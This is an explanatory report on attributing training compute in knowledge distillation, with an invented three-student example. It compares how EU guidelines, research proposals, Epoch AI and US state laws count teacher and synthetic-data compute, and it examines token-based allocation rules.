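# Dividing the compute of a shared teacher model or synthetic dataset among the student models that use it

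## What is shared when one teacher trains many students

Knowledge distillation means training one machine-learning model on the outputs of another. With language models, a large model (the teacher) produces text or probabilities, and a usually smaller model (the student) is trained to reproduce them. The aim is a student that keeps much of the teacher's ability but takes far less compute to run.

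One teacher often serves several students. Meta distilled its medium and small Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth, as the research group Epoch AI notes. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a set of compact models on reasoning text from its R1 model, one of many cases in Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). Part of the computation behind each of these students was done once, by the teacher, for all of them, so stating a student's total requires deciding how much of the teacher's share to assign to it. This problem does not arise for a model trained alone. The amount to assign depends first on what the students have in common, which varies with how they learn.

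### How a student learns from a teacher

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Text is the simplest thing to share. The teacher answers a large set of prompts, the developer discards the bad answers, and the student trains on the rest by predicting each next token, just as it would on human writing. The remaining answers form an ordinary file that students of any size or design can train on. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) ran their teacher once per dataset and used the same text for students of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Other organisations can also use the file. For the experiments in *On-Policy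 Distillation*, Thinking Machines Lab trained its own student on OpenThoughts-3, a public collection of reasoning answers written by a different model, QwQ-32B.

A generated token records only the teacher's final choice, but the probabilities behind it also show which other tokens were likely. A student can train to match this whole distribution. In the stored version of this method, the teacher reads a fixed body of text once and the developer saves its probabilities at every position. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, give reuse as a main advantage, because the compute-intensive teacher runs only once and the saved file can then train a whole family of smaller models. Unlike plain text, the saved probabilities refer to the teacher's vocabulary, so in the basic form of the method the student has to split text into the same tokens as the teacher.

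Storage is the other difficulty. Anshumann and colleagues estimate that saving every probability for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary, so developers save a small part of each distribution. Their choice of which part to save affects whether the file is worth reusing. A 300-million-parameter student trained with only the teacher's 12 most likely tokens at each position predicted text worse than the same student trained without a teacher (a loss of 2.87 against 2.81, where lower is better). Using about 12 tokens drawn at random, in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, gave a loss of 2.75, the same as using the full distribution. A file of such draws is a manageable size. *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* (2026) puts it at 19.2 terabytes for 100 billion tokens, with 64 draws per position at 3 bytes each.

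Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, describe a third option. A model computes its probabilities from its final hidden state, a much shorter list of numbers, which it multiplies by a fixed matrix. Saving the hidden state therefore saves the entire distribution. For Qwen3-8B, this takes 8,192 bytes per position, against 303,872 for all the logits, and one such file can serve several students with different training objectives. But each student must repeat the multiplication, a small part of the teacher's calculation, during its own training. This adds 0.6 to 2.1 billion FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication) of compute per token for the teachers examined in the paper.

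In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text instead of the teacher, and the teacher scores it. The student responds to a prompt, and the teacher processes the response in one pass to compute the probability it would have given each token. Training then raises the student's probability for tokens that the teacher rates higher than the student does, and lowers it for tokens that the teacher rates lower. The updated student writes new responses, and the process repeats. Thinking Machines Lab explains that a student trained only on the teacher's text never sees its own mistakes in training, so one early mistake can take it further and further from anything it has seen. By 2026 the method had become common among leading developers, and Hugging Face reports its use for DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Qwen3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

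In on-policy distillation, the teacher's output is hard to share among students. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the most common version, in which the teacher produces one score per token, the probability it assigns to the token the student chose. These scores take up very little space, but they apply only to sentences that one student wrote at one stage of its training. A second student writes different sentences, so it needs new scores.

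Researchers have found a partial way around this. In *Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026), the student writes all its attempts before the on-policy stage begins, the teacher scores them once, and the student trains on the stored scores. On mathematics and coding tasks this roughly matched live scoring, and for an 8-billion-parameter student it cut the compute from 120 to 30 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). It worked reliably only if the same teacher had also written the text for the student's earlier fine-tuning. The method failed on questions that a model answers by searching in several steps, according to *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The student's average score fell about 3 points below its starting point with each of two teachers, while live scoring raised it by 1.8 and 3.2 points. Storing the teacher's probabilities for several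 candidate tokens at selected positions eliminated this drop and did slightly better than live scoring, with about a tenth of the GPU-hours.

Neither method produces scores that all students can share. The stored attempts come from the starting version of the student that trains on them. Repeat runs of that student, for instance with different settings, can reuse the file, but a student with a different starting point needs its own attempts and scores. Otherwise it would be training on another model's output, which on-policy distillation is meant to avoid.

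| What the teacher provides | Who can use it again |
|---|---|
| Generated text | Any student |
| Stored probabilities or hidden states for a fixed text | Students that train on that text and, in the basic method, share the teacher's vocabulary |
| Live scores of a student's attempts | Nobody else |
| Stored scores of attempts by a student's starting version | Repeat runs from the same starting version |
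| The teacher model itself | Any student, at the price of running the teacher again |

The last row applies in every case, because students share the training of the teacher even when they share no text or scores.

### Three amounts of compute

This report distinguishes three quantities, as Epoch AI does for distillation. *Teacher training compute* is the FLOP used to make the teacher. *Generation compute* is the FLOP the teacher uses to produce the text or probabilities that students train on, including any scoring of a student's attempts. The third is the compute used to train the student itself. Teacher training compute and generation compute become *shared compute* when they serve more than one student. In on-policy distillation, students usually share the teacher's training compute but not the compute used to score their attempts.

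Two approximations give all three amounts:

- training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
- generation ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The factor of 2 arises because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains. Generating text and scoring existing text both need only a forward pass, so the same approximation covers both.

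Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error. For every layer, this means calculating how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The second result is used to repeat the calculation for the previous layer, whose outputs are those inputs. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows that each result takes a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass. Training therefore takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, so a teacher uses a third as much compute to generate a token as it used to train on one.

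Both formulas leave out attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, and *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that it exceeds the rest of the compute at around 64,000 tokens in a model with a hidden state of about 8,000 numbers. Because *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses small models and long contexts, it replaces the factor 2 with a more exact expression. For "mixture of experts" models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the parameter count should include only the active ones.

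The same paper puts the three amounts into one formula. With the simple approximations, for a student with Nₛ parameters that trains on Dₛ tokens, and a teacher with Nₜ parameters that trained on Dₜ tokens, it becomes:

compute ≈ 6NₛDₛ + *g* × 2NₜDₛ + *p* × 6NₜDₜ

The first term is the student's own training, the second is the teacher's work on the student's tokens, and the third is the teacher's training. The factors *g* and *p* set how much of the second and third terms counts, respectively. Busbridge and colleagues consider four cases. Both factors are 0 if the teacher adds no compute, and both are 1 if a developer trains a teacher for a single student. Only *g* is 1 if the teacher already exists but still has to run. Only *p* is 1 if the developer must train the teacher but stores its logits for use by enough students. The four cases use only 0 and 1, but the definition allows any value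 in between, and dividing shared compute among students in effect means choosing such a value.

### Who needs a figure for each student

Regulators have to choose how to divide the compute of a shared teacher or dataset if their rules depend on training compute. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes, for example, that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. People who report AI's energy use face the same choice about energy, and Lambert and Luccioni recommend publishing both a student-only figure and a full-pipeline figure, with the assumptions about reuse stated.

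Developers need a rule for dividing a teacher's compute to tell which training method uses less. Thinking Machines Lab compared two ways of raising an 8-billion-parameter student from 60% to about 70% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Training on more teacher-written text would take an estimated 1.5e21 FLOP for the student and 3.4e21 for the teacher to write the text. On-policy distillation took 8.2e19 for the student and 8.4e19 for the teacher's scoring, a total of 1.66e20. If the text already exists, or serves so many training runs that each run's share of the writing compute is negligible, on-policy distillation uses about one-ninth as much compute (1.5e21 divided by 1.66e20 is about 9). If all the writing compute is assigned to this student, on-policy distillation uses about one-thirtieth as much (4.9e21 divided by 1.66e20 is about 30). The two comparisons involve the same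 training runs and differ only in how much of the writing compute they assign to the student. Neither includes the compute used to train the teacher.

Counting the compute used to train the teacher can reverse the decision to distill. Busbridge and colleagues find that a developer who wants a single student and has no teacher should train the student directly instead of distilling. Distillation can be worthwhile if a teacher already exists or will have other uses. The choice depends on how many students or other tasks share the teacher's training compute.

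### An example with three students

The following example is invented and uses round numbers, so that different rules can be applied to the same facts. All its FLOP figures are calculated using the two approximations above.

A developer trains a teacher with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher training compute is 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6e25 FLOP. The teacher then generates 1.25 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 400 billion × 1.25 trillion = 1e24 FLOP. Filtering removes 750 billion of these and leaves 500 billion *kept tokens*, which form the dataset. The example ignores the compute used to process prompts and filter the output.

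The rejected text matters for the accounting because the teacher used as much compute to generate a rejected token as a kept one. Each generated token took 8e11 FLOP. Dividing the total compute by only the kept tokens gives 2e12 FLOP per token, 2.5 times as much.

Three students each make one pass through all or part of the dataset. A student's *tokens drawn* are the kept tokens it trains on. Student A has 8 billion parameters and draws all 500 billion kept tokens. Student B is the same size and draws 300 billion of them. Student C has 2 billion parameters and draws 200 billion of B's 300 billion.

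| Student | Parameters | Tokens drawn | Own training (FLOP) | Generation compute as a multiple of own training | Teacher training compute as a multiple of own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 billion | 500 billion | 2.4e22 | 42 | 1,500 |
| B | 8 billion | 300 billion | 1.44e22 | 69 | 2,500 |
| C | 2 billion | 200 billion | 2.4e21 | 417 | 15,000 |

All three students use the 200 billion tokens that C draws, A and B share another 100 billion, and A alone uses the remaining 200 billion. Together they draw a trillion tokens from a dataset of 500 billion.

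The students' own training adds up to 4.08e22 FLOP. The shared compute is about 900 times as much, at 3.7e25 FLOP, of which 3.6e25 went to training the teacher and 1e24 to generating the dataset. The teacher has 50 times as many parameters as A and trained on 30 times as many tokens, so its training took 1,500 times as much compute as A's. Generating the dataset took about 42 times as much compute as A's training, because the teacher has 50 times as many parameters and generated 2.5 tokens for each one A trains on, but generation takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token where training takes 6.

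In real projects, the compute for generation can be much smaller relative to the student's training than it is for the invented students. In the Thinking Machines Lab estimate, the teacher used a little over twice as much compute to write the text as the student used to train, and the teacher was only four times the student's size. For Microsoft's phi-4, which relied heavily on synthetic text, Epoch AI puts generation at about 25% of the compute for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. A student that also trains on human text, or goes through the synthetic text several times, uses more compute for its own training without adding to the compute for generation. The invented students do neither, which keeps the arithmetic simple and makes the shared part as easy to see as possible.

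With these numbers, a student's compute figure depends mostly on the choice of rule. A's figure is 2.4e22 FLOP if only its own training is counted. Adding all the generation compute raises it to 1.02e24, and adding the teacher's training as well raises it to 3.7e25, more than 1,500 times the first figure. For C, the highest figure is more than 15,000 times the lowest.

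## What existing rules say about shared compute

None of the main published rules for counting training compute divides the compute of a shared teacher or dataset among the students that use it. Each rule either counts a given kind of shared compute in full for every student or excludes it for all of them. The rules differ on which kinds to count, and together they produce all three totals just calculated for student A.

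### The European Union's two counts

The most detailed official rule is in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing the Act's rules for these models with fines.

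The annex gives "training compute" two meanings. The narrow one covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Developers use it to check whether a model counts as general-purpose, and the Commission's indicative figure for that is 10^23 FLOP. The wide one, "cumulative" training compute, generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It applies to the test for systemic risk, which has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, also supports a wide count, since it lists synthetic data generation alongside pre-training and fine-tuning as part of the cumulative total.

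The wide count covers the compute used to generate a synthetic dataset, including discarded outputs, unless the dataset is publicly accessible. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best 10 and counts the compute for all 100, because finding the 10 required generating all of them. For the invented dataset, the developer would count the full 1e24 FLOP, not just the 4e23 that went into the kept tokens.

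Teacher training compute need not count either. The Commission's list of exclusions includes the training of "parent models" used in distillation and of auxiliary models such as reward models, which score a model's answers during training. This exclusion keeps student A's total at 1.02e24 FLOP, about a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. Counting the teacher's training would put both A and C, the smallest student, far above the threshold.

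The annex has no explicit rule for the compute a teacher uses to produce probabilities for a student to match. This compute probably counts, because the exclusion covers only the training of the parent model and the general rule covers everything that contributed to capabilities. It is less clear whether the exemption for public synthetic datasets applies to a file of saved probabilities that a developer publishes. The file resembles such a dataset, but the Commission's reason for the exemption is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data, and a file of probabilities is easy to distinguish from ordinary web text.

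When a developer merges models or initialises a new model with existing weights, however, the training compute behind those weights counts toward the new model's total. If the developer had made A by cutting the teacher down to 8 billion parameters and training it further, A's total would include the teacher's 3.6e25 FLOP and exceed the threshold, whereas the version of A trained on the teacher's text stays at 1.02e24 FLOP.

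Developers may use any estimation method as long as, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For student A, 30% of 1.02e24 is about 3.1e23 FLOP, or 13 times the compute used for its own training. A's figure for the systemic-risk test is therefore almost entirely an estimate of generation compute, and an error in counting A's own training would barely change it.

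The European Commission's earlier draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025), was broader. It included synthetic data generation with no exemption for public data, so A's total would have been 1.02e24 whether or not the dataset was public. It also had no exclusion for parent models, though it did not mention teachers by name. The Commission recognised that a developer who gets a dataset from someone else may not know how much output the maker rejected, so it allowed reasonable estimates if the developer documented the method. The final exemption removes this difficulty for public datasets, but not for those a developer buys or receives privately.

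### Excluding what other models could reuse

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside experts how to count compute under the Act. Their study, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), recommends not counting the compute used to generate training text. The Commission excluded that compute only when the generated data was public. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

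They decide whether a computation counts by asking two questions:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for this particular model that depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes, and otherwise it does not. The reasoning is that a product which could serve other training runs is a transferable resource, like any standard dataset, and the compute used to make standard datasets does not count toward a model's total. Because the exclusion depends on whether the resource could be shared, the number of students that actually use it makes no difference. If A were the only student trained on the invented dataset, its figure would still be 2.4e22.

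AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, illustrates the purpose of the second question. By the study's estimate, the program used 5.4e13 FLOP to search for each move and about 1e11 FLOP to train on the result. The positions it produced were useful for training because they reflected its own ability at the time, and they would have been much less useful for training a different model. Erben and colleagues therefore count the search, which accounts for more than 99% of the compute.

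Generated text fails both questions, so Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to produce it and to train the model that wrote it. They also give the practical reason that no fixed amount of compute corresponds to one sample, since a developer might keep the best of 10 responses or the top 1% of 100. Another is that the compute may be unknown. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers, used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. These are real obstacles for someone who receives a finished dataset, but they matter much less to a developer who ran the teacher and can add up the compute for the whole generation run, including rejected output, without needing a figure per sample. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with recital 111, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge.

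One argument for excluding all generated text, made by Erben and colleagues, is that the compute count should not differ between a company that makes its own synthetic data and one that acquires it. The Commission's final rule does create a difference, since the compute used to generate text counts while the text is private but not once it is public.

### The problem of stored probabilities

The two questions give a less clear result when a student trains on a teacher's "soft labels", meaning the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens. Erben and colleagues list this kind of distillation among the processes that other training runs cannot easily reuse, so the teacher's compute would count. This is right for on-policy distillation, where the teacher's scores fit only one student.

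It is wrong for stored probabilities of a fixed text, which can serve several students, as Anshumann and colleagues point out. The teacher's pass over the text neither updates the student's parameters nor depends on the student's state, so the answer to both questions is no. The study's annex also gives a ground for excluding an operation if a developer could perform it at any time without affecting the outcome of training. Computing the stored probabilities meets that description too.

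The contradiction can change a student's figure by a factor of nearly 18. Suppose A had trained on the teacher's probabilities for 500 billion tokens of existing text. Running the teacher on that text would take 2 × 400 billion × 500 billion = 4e23 FLOP. A's total would be 4.24e23 FLOP if soft labels count and 2.4e22 FLOP if they do not.

Another of the study's cases involves results that can be stored but not reused for other models. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and it requires the probabilities that an earlier version of the same model assigns to those answers. A developer can compute these in advance and save them, but Erben and colleagues still count the compute because the saved probabilities are unsuitable for training other models. The amounts are small, and for Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, they put this whole stage at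 about 5e20 FLOP, against 4e25 for the original training. The same reasoning would exclude the compute for a teacher's probabilities for a fixed text, since other models can use those.

The most consistent version of the rule would count the compute a teacher uses to score a student's own attempts and exclude the compute it uses to produce probabilities for fixed text. This version is still awkward to apply when the teacher runs alongside the student on fixed text, because it produces the same numbers as a teacher that ran earlier, and the developer may not save them. Erben and colleagues say that how to attribute compute in distillation needs further work, but they are clearer about the teacher's own training. If the teacher is frozen, meaning that its parameters no longer change, only the compute for running it can count.

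Erben and colleagues also propose a significance rule. Developers could skip detailed tracking of operations that together take less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. The 20% figure is based on measurement error. Estimates based on hardware use and estimates based on parameter counts differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Taking the geometric mean of the two reduces the discrepancy to about 1.18, which they rounded up to 20%. A teacher's work can exceed this limit. In the Thinking Machines Lab comparison, scoring the student's attempts took about half of the total compute for on-policy distillation. For phi-4, generation made up about 20% of the compute for generation and pre-training combined, so it would fall roughly at the limit if generated text counted.

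### Counting everything upstream

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting far more. Its first principle is that a developer should count all the compute it spends upstream of the final system, including compute used to create datasets, train teachers and run experiments that it later discards. Under this principle, Student A's total would be at least 3.7e25 FLOP if the same developer had made the teacher.

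The main purpose of counting shared compute is to make thresholds harder to evade. Casper and colleagues describe a "distillation loophole", in which a developer trains a large teacher, distills it into a smaller model and reports only the compute used in the second step. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the training of R1, a model that DeepSeek distilled into it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the invented developer could do something similar by keeping the teacher in-house and releasing only the three students. None of the released models would then have a compute figure above 1.02e24 FLOP, although the developer had used 3.7e25 FLOP.

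This closes the loophole, but it makes the figure a poor measure of the individual student. The reported totals for A and C would both round to 3.7e25 FLOP and differ by less than 0.1%, although A's own training took ten times as much compute as C's. Both totals would also be slightly higher than the teacher's. This is a serious defect if the purpose of a threshold is to find the most capable models, as Erben and colleagues recommend, but it matters less if the purpose is to find developers with the resources to build such models.

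Under this principle, the result also depends on who owns the teacher. Developers count the compute they use through their own activities, purchases and partnerships, but exempt existing open resources. If A's developer had instead bought the dataset from another company, it would have to estimate the compute behind its purchase. That estimate plainly includes generating the dataset, for a total of 1.02e24. It is unclear whether it also includes some of the compute the seller used to train the teacher, since the buyer did not use that compute but may have helped pay for it.

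Casper and colleagues do not explain how to treat several student models from one project. They note, without giving details, that regulators may prefer to regulate developers or families of related models. Read literally, their principle counts all of the teacher's compute toward each student's total. They cite the Commission's 2025 draft guidelines in support of counting teacher compute, but the draft had no explicit rule on teachers, and the final guidelines exclude the compute used to train them.

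### Industry and database practice

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, has no rule for teachers or synthetic data. Its brief *Measuring Training Compute* recommends leaving out the compute used for discarded versions of a model, because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Separately trained models count as one model only if the developer combines them and trains the result further. A teacher is not combined with its student in this way, so the brief's reasoning suggests excluding the teacher's training compute. The brief gives less guidance on the compute used to generate synthetic data, since the student does learn from the generated text. Casper and colleagues read the brief as leaving the distillation loophole open.

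Epoch AI's database of AI models is a common source for compute figures. Its totals include pre-training and post-training (later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) but leave out synthetic data generation. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the database's methods, a model's total also includes the training compute of any pre-trained base model used as a component. If ten developers build on the same base model, all ten entries therefore include its full training compute, but if they each train a new model on the outputs of one teacher, none of the entries includes any of the teacher's training compute.

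Epoch AI's figure covers the model's own training, which can be a small part of what a developer spends. In a separate analysis of AI companies' budgets, Epoch AI counts synthetic data generation as research and development, along with experiments and basic research. It estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models.

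### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the statute's text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this total includes compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. The statute has no provision on distillation or synthetic data. It does not say that its list is complete, so it does not expressly exclude compute used to generate synthetic data, but it does not require developers to count that compute either.

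The original version of New York's RAISE Act covered large, expensive models and also models distilled from them. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the distilled models as smaller models with similar capabilities, trained using a larger model or its output. Under such a clause, a student is covered because of its teacher, so nobody has to decide how many of the teacher's FLOP to assign to it. The clause would not have covered student A, because the invented teacher's 3.6e25 FLOP is below the 10^26 threshold.

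The distillation clause never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the act on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that it removed the clause. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now matches California's almost word for word. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027.

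By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify whether it does. Both considerations weigh against any rule that makes a student model's compute figure depend on how many other students use the same teacher, since a developer may not know that number in advance.

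### How close the rules come to dividing

A *full charge* rule counts all the shared compute toward every student model that uses it. The few provisions that at first seem to require less than a full charge do not divide compute between students.

Under the Commission's rule, the compute a student counts may depend on how much of a dataset it uses. The rule covers the generation of the data on which the model trains, and student B trains on only 300 billion of the 500 billion kept tokens. The rule could be read to make B count the entire generation run, 1e24 FLOP, or only the compute for the tokens it used and a proportional share of the rejected output, 6e23 FLOP. C would count 4e23 FLOP on the second reading. But each student would still count the full compute for the 200 billion tokens that all three use. The students' generation figures add up to 3e24 FLOP on the first reading and 2e24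 on the second, while the teacher used 1e24.

Erben and colleagues avoid some double counting, but only within a single model. If a developer merges several specialised versions of one base model, the base model's compute counts once. If a developer combines ten separately trained models into a mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues suggest using the largest model's compute instead of the sum. Neither provision affects the compute that developers report for two separate students of the same teacher.

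They also considered whether a model's total could include the training compute of the auxiliary models that helped produce its data. They argue that even with complete records, nobody could say how much of that compute had turned into better data. And if someone did measure the improvement in the final model, there would be no reliable way to convert it back into FLOP. This is a strong objection to dividing compute according to each model's contribution to capability. A rule could instead divide shared compute in proportion to a simpler quantity, or *allocation key*, such as the number of tokens each student draws. The objection is weaker here, because tokens are easy to count and using them as a key requires no claim about what each one added to the student's ability.

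Existing rules therefore set the factors for generation compute and teacher training compute in Busbridge and colleagues' formula to 0 or 1. The table applies these rules to student A. The totals are calculated from the invented example and include the compute for A's own training. If a text has no provision on a kind of shared compute, the total leaves it out.

| Rule | Teacher training compute | Generation compute | Total for A (FLOP) |
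|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, general-purpose test | Excluded | Excluded | 2.4e22 |
| European Commission, systemic-risk test, private dataset | Excluded | Included | 1.02e24 |
| European Commission, systemic-risk test, public dataset | Excluded | Excluded | 2.4e22 |
| European Commission, April 2025 draft | No provision | Included | 1.02e24 |
| Erben and colleagues | Excluded | Excluded for text | 2.4e22 |
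| Casper and colleagues, teacher and student from one developer | Included | Included | 3.7e25 |
| Frontier Model Forum | No provision | No provision | 2.4e22 |
| Epoch AI | No provision | Excluded | 2.4e22 |
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | No provision | No provision | 2.4e22 |

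## Splitting by tokens drawn or by share of outputs used

The most direct way to divide shared compute is in proportion to use:

share = (the student's use ÷ all students' use) × shared compute

The fractions add up to 1, so the shares add up to the compute the teacher used. A rule with this property is called a *conserving rule*. The formula doesn't specify how to measure use, and choosing that measure, the allocation key, is most of the difficulty. No published compute rule works this way, so the shares below are illustrative calculations, first for the invented example and then from figures DeepSeek published about its own students.

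The obvious way to divide the generation compute is by tokens drawn. Suppose students A, B and C draw 500, 300 and 200 billion tokens, and generating the full trillion took 1e24 FLOP. A's share is then 50% (5e23 FLOP), B's is 30% (3e23) and C's is 20% (2e23). Adding the students' own training brings the totals to 5.24e23, 3.14e23 and 2.02e23 FLOP. If all the generation compute were counted for each student, each total would be slightly more than 1e24, so dividing it roughly halves A's total and cuts C's to a fifth.

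Under this rule, each token drawn carries 1e12 FLOP, half of the 2e12 FLOP behind each kept token, because the students draw each kept token twice on average. The amount per draw falls as more students use the dataset. Without A, B and C would draw 500 billion tokens between them, and B's share would double to 6e23 FLOP even though its training had not changed. B and C would also carry the compute for 200 billion kept tokens that neither of them trained on. A finer rule could split each token's compute among the students that use it, instead of dividing the total compute by all tokens drawn.

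### What "share of outputs used" can mean

A developer might instead assign each student a share of the teacher's compute equal to the share of the teacher's outputs that the student used. This rule divides each student's use by the teacher's output instead of by the students' combined use. "Output" can mean all the text the teacher generated or only the text that survived filtering.

| Student's tokens drawn as a share of | A | B | C | Sum |
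|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens drawn by the three students | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Kept tokens | 100% | 60% | 40% | 200% |
| All generated tokens | 40% | 24% | 16% | 80% |

If the three students' shares are measured against kept tokens, they total 2e24 FLOP, twice what the teacher used. Measuring them against all generated tokens instead gives a total of 8e23 FLOP, which leaves 2e23 FLOP of the teacher's compute unassigned.

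The sum of 80% is close to 100% only because two large errors nearly cancel. Leaving out the rejected text reduces the total to 40% of the teacher's compute, and counting each kept token once for every student that uses it then doubles that to 80%. A fourth student that drew 250 billion tokens would bring the sum to exactly 100% by coincidence, and a fifth would push it above 100%.

All three rows keep the students in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2, so any of them can be used to check whether A relied on the teacher more than C did. The choice of row matters when comparing a student with a fixed threshold or adding up the figures for a whole company.

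Counting answers instead of tokens would change the ratios too. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset of 804,745 samples used to train DeepSeek's compact students. General samples, such as writing and factual questions, make up 22% of the samples but only about 6% of the tokens, because they average 1,420 tokens while the mathematics samples average 6,094. A student that used only the general samples would look almost four times as dependent on the teacher by sample count as by token count. The teacher's compute grows with the number of tokens it generates, so tokens are the better unit.

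### Who should bear the discarded tokens

In the invented example, 6e23 of the 1e24 FLOP went into text that the developer threw away. The tokens-drawn rule divides this compute among the students along with the rest. The European Commission's reason for counting rejected samples also applies here. If they were left out, heavy filtering would appear to add no compute, and a developer who kept one answer in a hundred would report the same compute as one who kept them all.

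The amount discarded can be large in practice. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. Guo and colleagues report that creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. Over 24 hours in February 2025, DeepSeek's service for customers produced 168 billion tokens on an average of 226.75 machines with eight H800s each, according to company figures relayed by the Chinese-language site Wenxuecity (2025). At that rate, 5,000 GPU-hours would yield about 19 billion tokens, while the finished dataset contains about 4.3 billion. DeepSeek may therefore have generated four or five tokens for every one it kept. The estimate is rough because the 5,000 hours probably also cover checking the answers, and a service for customers has to read many long prompts.

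Spreading the rejected text evenly over all draws is fair only if every part of the dataset had a similar rejection rate. Suppose the 200 billion tokens that C draws are hard mathematics, and the teacher generated 800 billion tokens to get them. The other 300 billion kept tokens are easier material, selected from 450 billion generated. The teacher therefore generated four tokens for each mathematics token kept and 1.5 for each of the others. Weighting the draws by these numbers gives A about 42% of the generation compute, B 32% and C 27%. C's share rises from 2e23 to 2.7e23 FLOP because it uses only the part that took more compute per kept token. This method is more accurate, but the developer has to record rejections separately for each part of the dataset.

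Rejected text can also be useful later. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of the model Olmo3-7B, one trained on reasoning answers from Qwen3-8B that reached the right final answer and the other on answers that didn't. After 16 passes over the data, the copy trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 37.3% for the copy trained on right answers. It also scored 29.3% against 23.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but was slightly behind on the 2025 AIME problems. The researchers suggest that wrong answers tend to come from harder problems, which may be useful to train on even when the answer is wrong.

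If a fourth student in the invented example trained on 250 billion of the rejected tokens, those tokens would no longer be waste and should count as tokens drawn. The new student would take 2e23 FLOP, and A's share would fall from 5e23 to 4e23.

### Repeated passes over the same text

If C makes five passes over its 200 billion tokens instead of one, and every pass counts as use, C's use rises to a trillion tokens and the total to 1.8 trillion. C's share rises from 20% to about 56%, or 5.6e23 FLOP, while A's falls to 2.8e23 and B's to 1.7e23. C's longer training nearly halves the compute assigned to A and B, even though the teacher has generated no extra text.

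Extra passes over the same data can help a student. When Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 32 passes on 1,600 reasoning answers, it averaged 39% on the two AIME sets and GPQA. It averaged 17% after one pass over 51,200 answers, which takes the same number of training updates. So it makes some sense to treat a student that makes five passes as a heavier user of the data.

But the student's total already includes the compute for those passes. When C makes five passes instead of one, its own training compute rises from 2.4e21 to 1.2e22 FLOP. Raising its share of the teacher's compute as well would count the extra passes twice.

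Counting repeats also makes the rule easy to manipulate. A developer could train a throwaway student with 10 million parameters for ten passes over all 500 billion tokens. This would take only 3e20 FLOP, but the student would account for 5 trillion of the 6 trillion tokens drawn, and A's share would drop from 5e23 to 8.3e22 FLOP. Counting each token once per student would reduce the effect but not eliminate it, since the same tiny model would still be assigned a third of the generation compute after a single pass. A rule based on tokens drawn therefore needs some way to exclude throwaway students, such as counting only models that the developer releases or uses.

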